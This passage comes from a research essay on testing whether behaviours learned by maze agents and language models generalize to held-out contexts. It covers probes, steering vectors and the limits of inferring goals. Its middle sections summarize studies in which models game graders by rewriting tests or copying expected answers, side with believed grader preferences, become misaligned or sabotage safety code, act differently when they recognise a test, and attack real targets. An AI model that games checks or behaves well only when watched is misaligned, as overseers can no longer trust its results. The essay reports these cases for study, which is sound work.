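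Liu and Chen also checked unmodified models to see how common the problem is. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on later activations outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of edit on one task. The search that produced that edit had to avoid the directions the model was known to use, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary patching. The checks could also have missed pathways whose activations stayed in range.

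These findings affect how far each experiment on the cheese policy can be trusted. Setting one activation in channel 55 to +5.5 raised it to about nine times its usual peak, so the mouse's response is weak evidence of how the network normally finds cheese. Patching the channels from another maze used values the network had produced itself, though perhaps in new combinations. The team also chose the channels because they tracked the cheese, rather than by searching for edits that worked. In Liu and Chen's experiments, such searches were especially prone to finding hidden pathways.

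### How far probes and steering vectors carry

A probe learns from examples, as the policy does, so it can be just as unclear which cue it learned. If every training example contains both the information of interest and some other cue, the probe can rely on either. If it then fails in a new context, the network may represent the information differently there, or the probe may have learned the wrong cue.

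*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) examined this with probes that distinguish true from false statements in the language model Llama 3.3 70B. The probes covered five types of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own type, where 0.5 is guessing, and did well on the other four. They scored only about 0.55 when the model changed its answer to agree with a user.

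They did equally badly when a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues counted a true statement as a lie in this setting because it went against what the user had asked for. A probe trained in this setting scored about 0.28 on the ordinary types of truth. A score that far below 0.5 means the probe usually ranked false statements above true ones, probably because it was trained with false statements labeled as honest.

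A probe trained on all the settings together did well on all of them, so a general signal was present even though most of the narrower probes had missed it. But when Ying and colleagues steered the model along this general direction, its answers became slightly worse, whereas steering along directions specific to one type of truth made it more confident in correct answers. The general direction may therefore not be what produces truthful answers.

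Steering vectors can transfer well between contexts. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, gave language models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. They used steering vectors to make the models mention the hint in their written reasoning. In the largest of three models, the share of answers that mentioned the hint rose by 26 percentage points on one set of questions, 10 on another and 6 on a third. Vectors built from one type of hint or one set of questions generally worked about as well on other hints or questions as vectors built for those.

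The vectors had no reliable effect in the two smaller models. In all three, steering worked no better for hints whose mention a probe could predict more accurately, which is further evidence that the presence of information in a network doesn't mean the network uses it. Results also depend on where an experimenter applies a vector. The rise of only 6 points on the third set does not by itself show poor transfer, because vectors built from those same questions did no better there.

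Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, report less success with 36 vectors for writing styles, such as a formal tone or rhyming lines. They built and tuned the vectors on short questions, then used them in two models to write summaries and emails. Many of the styles became much weaker, especially in the summaries, though one became stronger in both models. They used different automated judges and scoring scales for the short questions and the later tasks, so some of the apparent changes may come from the scoring.

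Averages can hide failures even within one context. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built steering vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven had the intended effect on average, but they often had the opposite effect on individual examples. A transfer test should therefore report how many cases in the held-out contexts moved in the intended direction and how many moved in the opposite direction.

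A vector can fail in a new context even if the behaviour has the same source there. The vector for removing cheese, for example, was specific to one cheese position, even though the same channels tracked the cheese throughout the maze. To test for a shared source, an experimenter could build a new vector in each held-out context, restrict it to the channels found in the original contexts, and check whether subtracting it still stops the mouse from seeking the cheese.

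## Held-out tests on language models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning on problems that software can check. For example, the model writes a program, a grader runs it against tests, and the model earns a reward if the program passes. Sometimes the model can pass without solving the problem, such as by rewriting the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking, and training reinforces it just as it does real solutions.

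As with a habit of collecting keys, we can ask whether a model's habit of exploiting graders is general or tied to its training contexts. The object of this habit is a flawed grader, and the context is everything else about the task, such as whether the model is writing code or a letter. In a no-use test, there is no grader to exploit.

### From one exploit to another

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which cheating is easy to detect. The model has to combine some numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file, and it can also edit a second file that contains the test. Training rewarded any submission that passed the test, but the researchers also checked each answer against the original problem and counted a submission as a hack if it passed the test with a wrong answer.

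Only two of eight models learned to hack when trained directly with reinforcement learning. The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, o4-mini, which had cheated without being asked to in about 1.2% of them. After this fine-tuning, reinforcement learning raised the hacking rate of one previously honest model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to 96%.

The 4,000 training problems were all arithmetic puzzles. Khalifa and colleagues used HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, as the held-out context. They showed the models up to three tests for each problem and hid the rest. A solution counted as a hack if it simply returned the visible tests' expected answers. Another language model judged which solutions were hacks, and its judgments agreed moderately to substantially with those of human judges.

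The share of hacks rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. During training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had rewritten the test so that it always passed, but on HumanEval the models copied expected answers into their code. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit the reward rather than one particular trick. Although HumanEval was held out from training, copying answers still helped the models pass the visible tests, so the result doesn't show whether they would exploit tests when doing so had no use.

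These percentages count only solutions that passed the visible tests, so the share of hacks would also rise if a model became worse at honest programming. If a model cheats on 3 problems out of 100 and solves 72 honestly, hacks make up 4% of its passing solutions. To reach 41% without cheating more often, it would have to solve only about 4 honestly. A loss of skill that large is possible but unlikely to explain the whole increase. Training runs that subtracted part of the reward for each hack provide better evidence. Larger penalties reduced the share of hacks on HumanEval from 38% to 15%, which suggests that the reward for hacking caused much of the transfer.

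#### From code to letters

HumanEval still involves code and visible tests. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested transfer to tasks less like training. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a language model from OpenAI, in multi-step coding environments that could all be hacked. One held-out set consisted of programming problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so the model could pass only by cheating or by writing code for special cases. Its hacking rate on these problems rose from 3% to 38%.

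The other set came from *School of Reward Hacks*, which Taylor, Chua and colleagues published in August 2025. It contains harmless tasks whose prompts reveal a flawed way of scoring the answer. In one, the model writes a thank-you note and is scored on how many phrases like "grateful" the note contains. Taylor and colleagues trained models to imitate examples of such exploits and found that the models then misbehaved in other ways outside the training tasks, where the exploits would not have helped.

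Khursheed and colleagues used these tasks only for testing. Training gpt-oss-20b on code raised its hacking rate on them only slightly. The new habit may have been partly tied to code, but the model often hacked these tasks before training, so there was less room for an increase.

The researchers also trained versions of the model to follow a set of written rules, including one against gaming evaluations, before training them in the hackable environments. These versions still learned to hack the coding tasks, but they hacked the thank-you notes and similar tasks about half as often as gpt-oss-20b. They had also hacked these tasks less before the coding training, so the comparison shows that some of that earlier difference remained, though the coding training may still have affected these tasks.

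A good habit can also fail to carry over to a new context. While training the models on code, Khursheed and colleagues also rewarded them for following their rules in single-turn conversations, which included questions about not gaming a metric. These conversations made up about a quarter of each training step but did not reduce hacking in code. Because the coding tasks rewarded hacking at the same time, we can't tell whether the habit was limited to conversation or was outweighed by the reward for hacking.

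### Chat tests and agentic tests

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025) studied versions of Anthropic's Claude models that had learned to hack coding tasks in the company's own training environments. Khalifa and colleagues summarise that the models later cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code in unrelated settings. Neither behaviour exploits a grader, so the training had affected more than how the models passed tests.

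The researchers then gave the models ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts, using reinforcement learning to reward responses that people prefer. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the misbehaviour disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original misbehaviour remained in some agentic tests, where a model uses tools to carry out a task.

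The misbehaviour had appeared in both kinds of test before the safety training, so the good behaviour reinforced by that training was context-bound. The chat tests could not have revealed this because they resembled the safety training, and an experimenter who used only chat tests would have concluded that the problem was solved.

The 70% is the highest figure across the tests, not the average. Agentic tests also differ from chats in several ways at once, such as tools, task length and the amount of code. To find out which of these the good behaviour depends on, an experimenter could present the same ethical choice in a chat, in a chat with tools, and in a long task with tools.

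#### Describing the exploit as allowed

MacDiarmid and colleagues also changed how the training prompt described the exploit. When the prompt presented hacking as acceptable, misbehaviour outside the coding tasks fell by 75–90%, according to Dubiński and colleagues. This is inoculation prompting, which the earlier "evil assistant" example also used. The tests did not include the training prompt, so they could not show whether the remaining misbehaviour was limited to situations that resembled that prompt.

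Dubiński and colleagues examined this possibility in smaller experiments. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for wrong answers, and then asked it unrelated questions. With the training prompt present, 21.6% of its answers were misaligned when another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. The model trained on its own answers gave no misaligned answers under two other prompts with similar wording.

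Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. Under the training prompt, 3.1% of DeepSeek-V3.1's answers were misaligned, compared with 18.4% in an experiment without reasoning. Anthropic's models also learned from their own outputs and used reasoning, so Anthropic's result may be more robust than the fine-tuning experiments suggest. But Dubiński and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, so they could not test this directly.

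The cues that bring a behaviour back can be hard to guess. The GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the "evil assistant" instruction also misbehaved when the prompt said "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". In another experiment, a prompt telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters made it adopt the character it had learned under the opposite instruction. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts which bring back more of a behaviour tend to produce activations closer to those of the training prompt. An experimenter could use this similarity to choose test prompts at several distances from the training prompt.

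Mixing good examples with bad ones can also make the bad behaviour depend on a cue. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on data that was one-fifth insecure code and four-fifths helpful conversation. On the usual questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When a prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings, 22.3% were misaligned. Training on the conversations favoured limiting the bad behaviour to contexts that looked like code.

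#### Habit or character

When hacking transfers broadly, the cause could also be a change in the model's general character. But a model that has learned only a general hacking heuristic should exploit graders in new tasks without becoming more deceptive or harmful where there is nothing to exploit. Yudelson and Ivanov found something close to this in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained two models in varied coding environments, and both hacked in environments with a different structure without becoming severely misaligned. Khursheed and colleagues also found almost no severe misalignment after training on hackable code.

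Other training can have broader effects. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce Anthropic's result outside its production systems. They report more severe examples of misalignment when a prompt introduced the hacks, but a higher overall rate of misalignment in some runs where the models had learned about the hacks from documents. The explanation may therefore depend on how a model learned to hack.

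### Following a grader that nobody mentioned

A model might also learn a broader heuristic of doing whatever it thinks a grader wants. As long as the grader rewards what users want, this looks the same as helping users. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader.

They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which OpenAI's grader rewarded one choice and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents did not describe how AI models behave, so the copies had no examples to imitate. Let $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ be how often the first copy makes choice $f$ when it believes the grader wants $f$ and the developers don't. The influence of the grader relative to the developers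 is then

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

The second term is the rate for the other copy. A positive result means that the model tends to side with the grader.

The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool. It could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise.

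| Version of o3 | Broke promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's influence grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The run had reinforced high scores from graders, and the held-out element was an invented preference that no real grader had rewarded. Following this preference didn't benefit the model, because its weights were fixed during the test. But the model had no way to know this, just as the agent in the maze without locks had never seen a useless key. The test therefore shows that the late version acted on what it believed a grader wanted. It doesn't show that the model would do so if it knew there was no grader.

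The late version might also have been more easily influenced by documents in general. To check this, the researchers taught the models invented preferences about neutral features of code, such as single or double quotation marks, and tested them on 14 kinds of coding task. The documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or European Union law, and also set these three against one another. The grader's average influence grew during training in each of its pairings, while the gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

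The increase was clear in short Python problems and in the promise test, but results were mixed in two other kinds of task. Højmark and colleagues do not know why, though the models may have recalled the documents less often in those tasks. They limit their claims to the tasks they tested, and their evidence about change over training comes from a single run.

They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks, where the models learned to rewrite the tests. The grader's average influence on one feature of the models' code rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned rewriting tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than that exploit, at least within coding.

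Models can also think about graders without any such documents. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied reasoning about how a task is graded or supervised. They report on OpenAI's research blog that this reasoning increased during capabilities training in o3 and newer models, including in games. A critical essay, *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, examines their transcripts. In one, o3 answers a question from a test of situational awareness, where thinking about tests is unsurprising. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that such reasoning is often useful and not harmful in itself.

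### Shared signals inside the models

A model's written reasoning does not show all of this concern with graders. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, steering against the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. These were training episodes, so a grader was present even when unmentioned.

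*Breaking Bad* (2026) reports a direction in a model's activations that tracks how badly a task is going. Subtracting it reduced cheating on a task where the model normally cheated 97% of the time, and adding it on another task raised the cheating rate from 41% to 87%. The direction affected cheating in both tasks, but moderate steering did so by changing how long the model kept trying honest solutions, so the tasks may share a signal for giving up on honest work rather than one for exploiting graders. A transfer test would also have to apply the same edit in both tasks.

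### What the model learned earlier

Few contexts are completely new to a language model, because it is trained on a vast amount of text before reinforcement learning begins. A maze agent, by contrast, has encountered only its training mazes. The language model's training text may include problems from HumanEval, which has been public since 2021, and descriptions of people cheating on tests.

The simplest control is to run the model on the held-out tasks before training, as Khalifa and colleagues did. But this can miss some earlier influences, because a model that hardly ever hacks at first may still be ready to learn hacking quickly. Khalifa and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning small models on 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B hacked about 19% of the time if 5% of the solutions had been hacks, and around half the time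 if 10% or 20% had been.

Earlier reinforcement learning causes a similar problem, because a new model may already have learned to exploit graders. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) therefore used models from late 2024, before reinforcement learning on checkable problems became standard. Another control is to invent the context. o3 could not have learned the false preferences in Højmark and colleagues' documents from earlier text, although it could have learned what a grader is.

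### When the prompt supplies the motive

A language model may exploit a grader because the prompt asks it to. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* compared models with and without a request to look for hacks. Without the request, GPT-OSS models still hacked in about 25% of cases, but the rate for Qwen models fell below 5%. An experimenter who always included the request would have overestimated how often the Qwen models hacked unprompted.

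A prompt that forbids hacking can show whether a model hacks only because it is following instructions. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model hacked in 49.8% of its responses under the training prompt and 53.6% under one that prohibited hacking, so it wasn't following instructions. But a prohibition still mentions hacking, and Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts opposite in meaning to the training prompt can act as cues. A test therefore also needs a prompt that doesn't mention hacking.

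### Being tested as a context

If a model behaves well only when it recognises that it is being tested, adding more tests it can recognise won't reveal the problem, because they all share the cue that triggers the good behaviour.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews evidence that leading models, when asked, can tell tests from real use well above chance, but points out that this doesn't show they notice the difference while working. Models can also be wrong. Khursheed and colleagues mention an incident in which a Claude model kept attacking real targets because it had argued that they were simulated.

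The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which adding thoughts about being tested to a model's reasoning had little effect on several openly available models. In other experiments, such thoughts made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests and made other models less likely to act covertly. Recognising a test can also interfere with tests of reward-seeking. In one example, Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's and the user's conflicting preferences in the prompt, and GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and sided with the user. This is one reason they taught models about the grader through documents instead.

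Editing a model's reasoning can control for its recognition that it is being tested, but only when the model puts that recognition into words. Fine-tuning on documents about how evaluations work made some models score as safer even though they never mentioned being tested. Steering a model's activations towards those typical of real use can also control for this unstated recognition. Researchers checked the method on a model they had trained to add type hints (labels in Python code) only during evaluations. Steering reduced the hints, so the method works at least on a habit with a known trigger.

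The same control would help in a held-out test of reward hacking. Suppose a model hacks 40% of its training tasks but only 5% of a new kind of task. If steering it towards real use raises the rate on the new tasks to 35%, while random steering of the same strength leaves it at 5%, the model probably hacked less because it recognised the test rather than because the kind of task was new.

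## What each kind of result allows one to conclude

Suppose an agent trained in mazes with keys and chests goes for the keys in every held-out maze, and the experimenter has ruled out accidents by running the same mazes without keys. It is tempting to conclude that the agent wants keys and will always collect them. That conclusion combines five claims:

1. The agent went for keys in the mazes tested.
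2. Its key-collecting is general over the range those mazes came from.
3. A single mechanism in the network produces it.
4. The agent pursues keys for their own sake.
5. It will also go for keys in mazes outside that range.

Every claim after the first needs an assumption that the test doesn't establish. The claims are also less dependent on each other than their numbering suggests. For example, someone who accepts the second claim can predict what the agent will do in most mazes of the tested kind without deciding whether the third or fourth is true.

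### From the tested mazes to a range

The second claim requires the tested mazes to be distinguishing contexts and a fair sample of the range. A sceptic can always reply that the mazes shared a cue nobody thought of. For example, software that varies the walls and the number of chests might still put every key in a dead end, and the habit might depend on dead ends. Experimenters can't list every cue, but they can test any suggested cue with mazes that lack it. Building some mazes with different software, or by hand, also removes cues that nobody has noticed.

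Bayes' rule shows how much a success is worth. The numbers here are invented. Suppose an experimenter gives even odds that a heuristic is general or context-bound. A general one carries over to a new context with probability 0.9, since the agent sometimes gets lost. A context-bound one carries over with probability 0.3, because 30% of new contexts happen to contain its cue. After one success, the odds are

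$$\frac{P(\text{general}\mid\text{success})}{P(\text{bound}\mid\text{success})} = \frac{0.5}{0.5}\times\frac{0.9}{0.3} = 3,$$

so the probability that the heuristic is general rises from 0.50 to 0.75. A second, independent success multiplies the odds by three again and brings the probability to 0.90.

Multiplying a second time is valid only if the second context had an independent 30% chance of containing the cue. If it has the same cues as the first context, a context-bound heuristic that worked there will work again. Let $s$ be the chance that the second context repeats the conditions that decided the first result. After one success, the probability of another is $s + 0.9(1-s)$ for a general heuristic and $s + 0.3(1-s)$ for a context-bound one.

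| Chance that the second context repeats the first ($s$) | Probability of a general heuristic after two successes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.75 |

In the last row, a thousand more successes of the same kind would still leave the probability at 0.75.

Philosophers of science discuss this as the variety-of-evidence thesis. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, describe it as the view that, other things being equal, evidence from independent lines of investigation confirms a hypothesis more than repetitions of similar studies do. But Claveau and Grenier (2017), in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, show that it can fail no matter how likely the sources of evidence are to be unreliable.

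One exception arises when the measuring instrument is in doubt. Suppose an automated judge of whether a language model cheats has a 20% chance of working perfectly. If it doesn't work, it answers "cheated" at random 20% of the time. Starting from even odds, two "cheated" verdicts from one judge make it 88% likely that the model cheats, while one such verdict from each of two judges makes it only 84% likely. A broken judge would seldom answer "cheated" twice, so the repetition is evidence that the judge works.

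Repeating a context doesn't help rule out reliance on a shared cue, because the context-bound explanation also predicts the second success. This fits the philosopher Paul Horwich's account, in which varied evidence is stronger because it eliminates more rival hypotheses. *Variety of evidence and the elimination of hypotheses* argues that his account justifies preferring varied evidence only in a fairly narrow range of cases, but choosing held-out contexts seems to be one of them. A new maze is worth adding if an explanation not yet ruled out predicts that the agent will ignore the key there.

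### One mechanism or many

The third claim assumes that separate habits would not all have carried over. This assumption is least safe after broad training, because an agent with separate habits for a hundred kinds of maze may have one that suits almost any new maze. Suppose separate habits would succeed in 80% of new contexts and a single mechanism in 90%. Ten independent successes would then multiply the odds in favour of a single mechanism by only $(0.9/0.8)^{10} \approx 3.2$, about as much as one success did in the earlier example.

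Internal evidence from a transfer test can support a stronger conclusion. But several habits could use the same key detector, and disabling it would weaken them all. To rule this out, the experimenter has to repeat the test on components closer to the choice of a move.

### Pursuing something for its own sake

The fourth claim requires that expected usefulness does not explain the behaviour, so the evidence for it has to include no-use tests. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a no-use test on gpt-oss-20b. The model moved through small text grids towards a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key in every run. When the door was removed, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, although the prompt had explained what keys and doors do.

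Usefulness therefore accounts for most of the model's key-collecting. The remaining 17% could come from an attraction to keys or from mistakes in navigation. Arghal and colleagues point out that 75% of the model's wrong moves took it closer to the key. But only about 3% of its moves were wrong, and some random wrong moves would also have taken it closer to the key.

In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and the model took the one with a useless key in about 67% of runs. An agent that pursued only the goal could have done the same, since collecting the key did not lengthen the path. The 67% should be compared with how often the model takes that path when the key is missing, which need not be half the time.

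#### What behaviour cannot reveal about goals

Even a perfect series of no-use tests leaves the problem that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Researchers have long known this from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) separate harmless ambiguity, which they call representational unidentifiability, from ambiguity that matters. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four situations lead to the same choices everywhere as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because the two sets differ only in units and starting point.

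Experimental unidentifiability arises when two reward functions would lead to different choices somewhere, but not in the environments observed so far. Langosco and colleagues compare it to the ambiguity behind goal misgeneralization. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely choose how actions change the situation needs only a small number of environments to remove this ambiguity. The exception is an agent that values every outcome equally. It has no reason to prefer any action, so it might happen to behave exactly like an agent that collects keys.

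The proof assumes that the agent acts optimally, which few trained networks do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They were concerned with inferring what people want, but their argument applies to any policy. They describe an agent as a reward function $R$ together with a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into a policy $\pi$:

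$$\pi = p(R).$$

Even complete knowledge of $\pi$, including what the agent would do in situations it has never met, does not determine the agent's reward function. Any reward function is compatible with $\pi$, because a planner could ignore the reward function and always output $\pi$. The same key-collecting behavior could therefore come from an agent that values nothing and has fixed responses, one that values each action it takes and chooses whatever is most rewarding at that moment, or one that dislikes each of its actions and always chooses the worst one available.

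Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out these absurd-sounding descriptions. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any pair that produces $\pi$ has to contain nearly all the information in $\pi$. The absurd pairs are among the simplest because a few short instructions are enough to build them from $\pi$. A sensible pair can also be turned, with little added program length, into one with the opposite reward function and a planner that pursues the opposite of its reward. Choosing between such pairs takes assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal or planner, and we can't get those from observation alone.

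This objection doesn't affect the first two claims, since all the pairs predict the same actions from an unchanged agent. Their predictions differ once the agent's planning improves. An experimenter could train a key-collecting agent to navigate larger mazes without keys and then put keys back. An agent that values keys should use its new skill to reach them, while one with fixed responses may not. The extra training might also change the agent's attraction to keys, so the result would be evidence but not proof.

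Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise another difficulty, how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that seeks cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or cheese in this grid. The same difficulty arises with the word "general". If a mouse seeks cheese only near the corner, one could say it has a context-bound heuristic for seeking cheese or a general heuristic for seeking cheese near the corner.

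Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measure only shows how well a chosen formal model fits the system. An experimenter can avoid most of this problem for the second claim by naming the object and the range before the test, because whether the mouse then goes to the cheese doesn't depend on how anyone describes its goal. The problem affects the fourth claim more, because the agent might be pursuing the key, its colour or the event of picking something up. Tests that separate these possibilities can narrow the description, but further distinctions will always be possible.

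### Outside the tested range

The fifth claim requires the untested contexts to resemble the tested ones in whatever the behaviour depends on. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows how much this resemblance matters even for an ideal agent, which knows the true effects of its decisions in a tested environment and always chooses what it expects to work best.

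In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Blood pressure is at a certain level in 40% of patients. Among them, A always works and B works half the time. The system then has to treat patients whose blood pressure a second drug has fixed at that level. The original 40% give A an average advantage of $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$. But the observations contain nothing about how the other 60% would respond with their blood pressure changed, so the system might expect anything from a complete failure of A and success of B to the reverse. Its expected advantage for A could lie anywhere between

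$$0.2 - 0.6 = -0.4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.$$

An observer who had recorded every decision and its result still couldn't predict which treatment it would choose.

More generally, let $q$ be the share of tested cases that already had the changed feature, and $g$ the advantage of one decision over the other in those cases. In this simple setting, the observer can rule out the worse decision only if

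$$qg > 1-q, \qquad\text{or}\qquad q > \frac{1}{1+g}.$$

If the advantage is 0.5, more than two-thirds of the tested cases must already have had the feature. Testing more environments where some of the relevant features have already changed can narrow the possibilities. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent knows something has changed, but the change could be of any kind, its behaviour in the tested environment does not rule out any decision.

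These are limits on what an observer can guarantee, not on what is likely. They allow for any beliefs the agent could hold that fit its experience, but a real network's design and training make some of these beliefs far more likely than others. A network driven by heuristics may not choose actions by their expected results, so the formula may not apply to it.

The best answer to this objection is evidence about what the behaviour depends on. If tests have shown that key-collecting depends on the ratio of chests to keys but hardly at all on the walls, it is fairly safe to extrapolate to a maze with unfamiliar walls and the usual ratio. An experimenter can also run the network on pictures of the new context and check whether the relevant component responds as usual. For language models, one difference to check between the tested and new contexts is whether the model recognises that it is being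 tested. If further training changes the weights, no earlier result guarantees that the behaviour will persist.

### When the behaviour does not appear

Suppose an agent in a large held-out maze with few chests and new colours walks past a key it needs. The heuristic may be tied to its training contexts, but there are at least three other explanations, and each predicts a different result in a follow-up test.

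| Explanation | Follow-up test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The heuristic is context-bound | Restore one feature of the training mazes at a time | Key-collecting returns with a particular feature |
| The agent doesn't recognise the key | Restore only the key's usual appearance | The agent goes for the key |
| The agent can't navigate there | Put another object that it reliably seeks in the key's place | The agent fails to reach that object too |
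| Something else attracts the agent more | Move the rival object further away | The agent goes for the key |

Each follow-up should change as little as possible. If an experimenter removes a chest to see whether it was outweighing the key, this also changes the ratio of chests to keys, which may be the cue the heuristic depends on. Moving the chest further away tests the same thing without changing the ratio.

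Comparing an agent's move probabilities with and without the key can show whether it is weakly attracted to the key or not attracted at all, since a key can influence an agent that usually walks past it. Peli and Alex suspected that these probabilities near the decision square would have shown the effect of visual closeness more clearly than their records of whether the mouse got the cheese.

A difference in skill is easier to rule out as an explanation if the held-out contexts are no harder than the training ones. Arghal and colleagues found that their model made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls, though its task was the same. They found no significant difference when they reflected or rotated the grids, or swapped the start and the goal. Reflecting a cheese maze would move cheese from the top right to the top left and keep every path the same length. A network that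 has always started in the bottom left may still do worse in reflected mazes, so the experimenter should check that it can navigate them.

Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Everitt and others that adjusts directly for an agent's abilities. It estimates those abilities in controlled settings, then works out the best behaviour they allow. An agent that falls well short of this standard is failing to use abilities it has. The method assumes that the abilities are the same in both settings, which is uncertain in an unfamiliar context.

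Difficulty weakens the evidence from failures more than the evidence from successes. In the invented example, a general heuristic fails 10% of the time and a context-bound one 70%, so one failure lowers the probability that the heuristic is general from 0.50 to 0.125. If a harder maze reduces both success rates by a third, to 60% and 20%, a failure lowers that probability only to 0.33. A success still raises it to 0.75, because success remains three times as likely if the heuristic is general.

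### Combining behaviour with internal evidence

Internal tests can narrow down these explanations further. In the table below, a component is "at work" in a new context if changing it alters the agent's tendency to go for the object there, as it did in the original contexts.

| | Same component at work | Same component not at work |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour carries over** | Supports a shared mechanism across the tested range. Leaves open whether the component also serves other objects, and whether the agent values this one for its own sake. | Supports separate habits. Leaves open whether a backup took over or the intervention failed. |
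| **Behaviour does not carry over** | Supports a heuristic that is active but outweighed, or an agent that lacks the skill to act on it. Leaves open which of these it is. | Supports a context-bound heuristic or an unrecognised object. Leaves open whether the network detects the object but ignores it. |

A result in the top right cell still allows the claim that the behaviour is general over the tested range, but it weakens predictions beyond that range, because success in one context is then less reason to expect success in another.

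A probe can help interpret a result in the bottom right cell. If the probe can't detect the key in the new context but can once the key has its usual appearance, the agent probably failed to recognise it. If the probe detects the key in both cases, the information may be present without affecting the agent's choice, as would happen with a context-bound heuristic.

Results from real networks can fall between the cells, as they did for the cheese-seeking policy. If a heuristic weakens with distance, the experimenter should report the size of both effects at each distance instead of choosing a cell.
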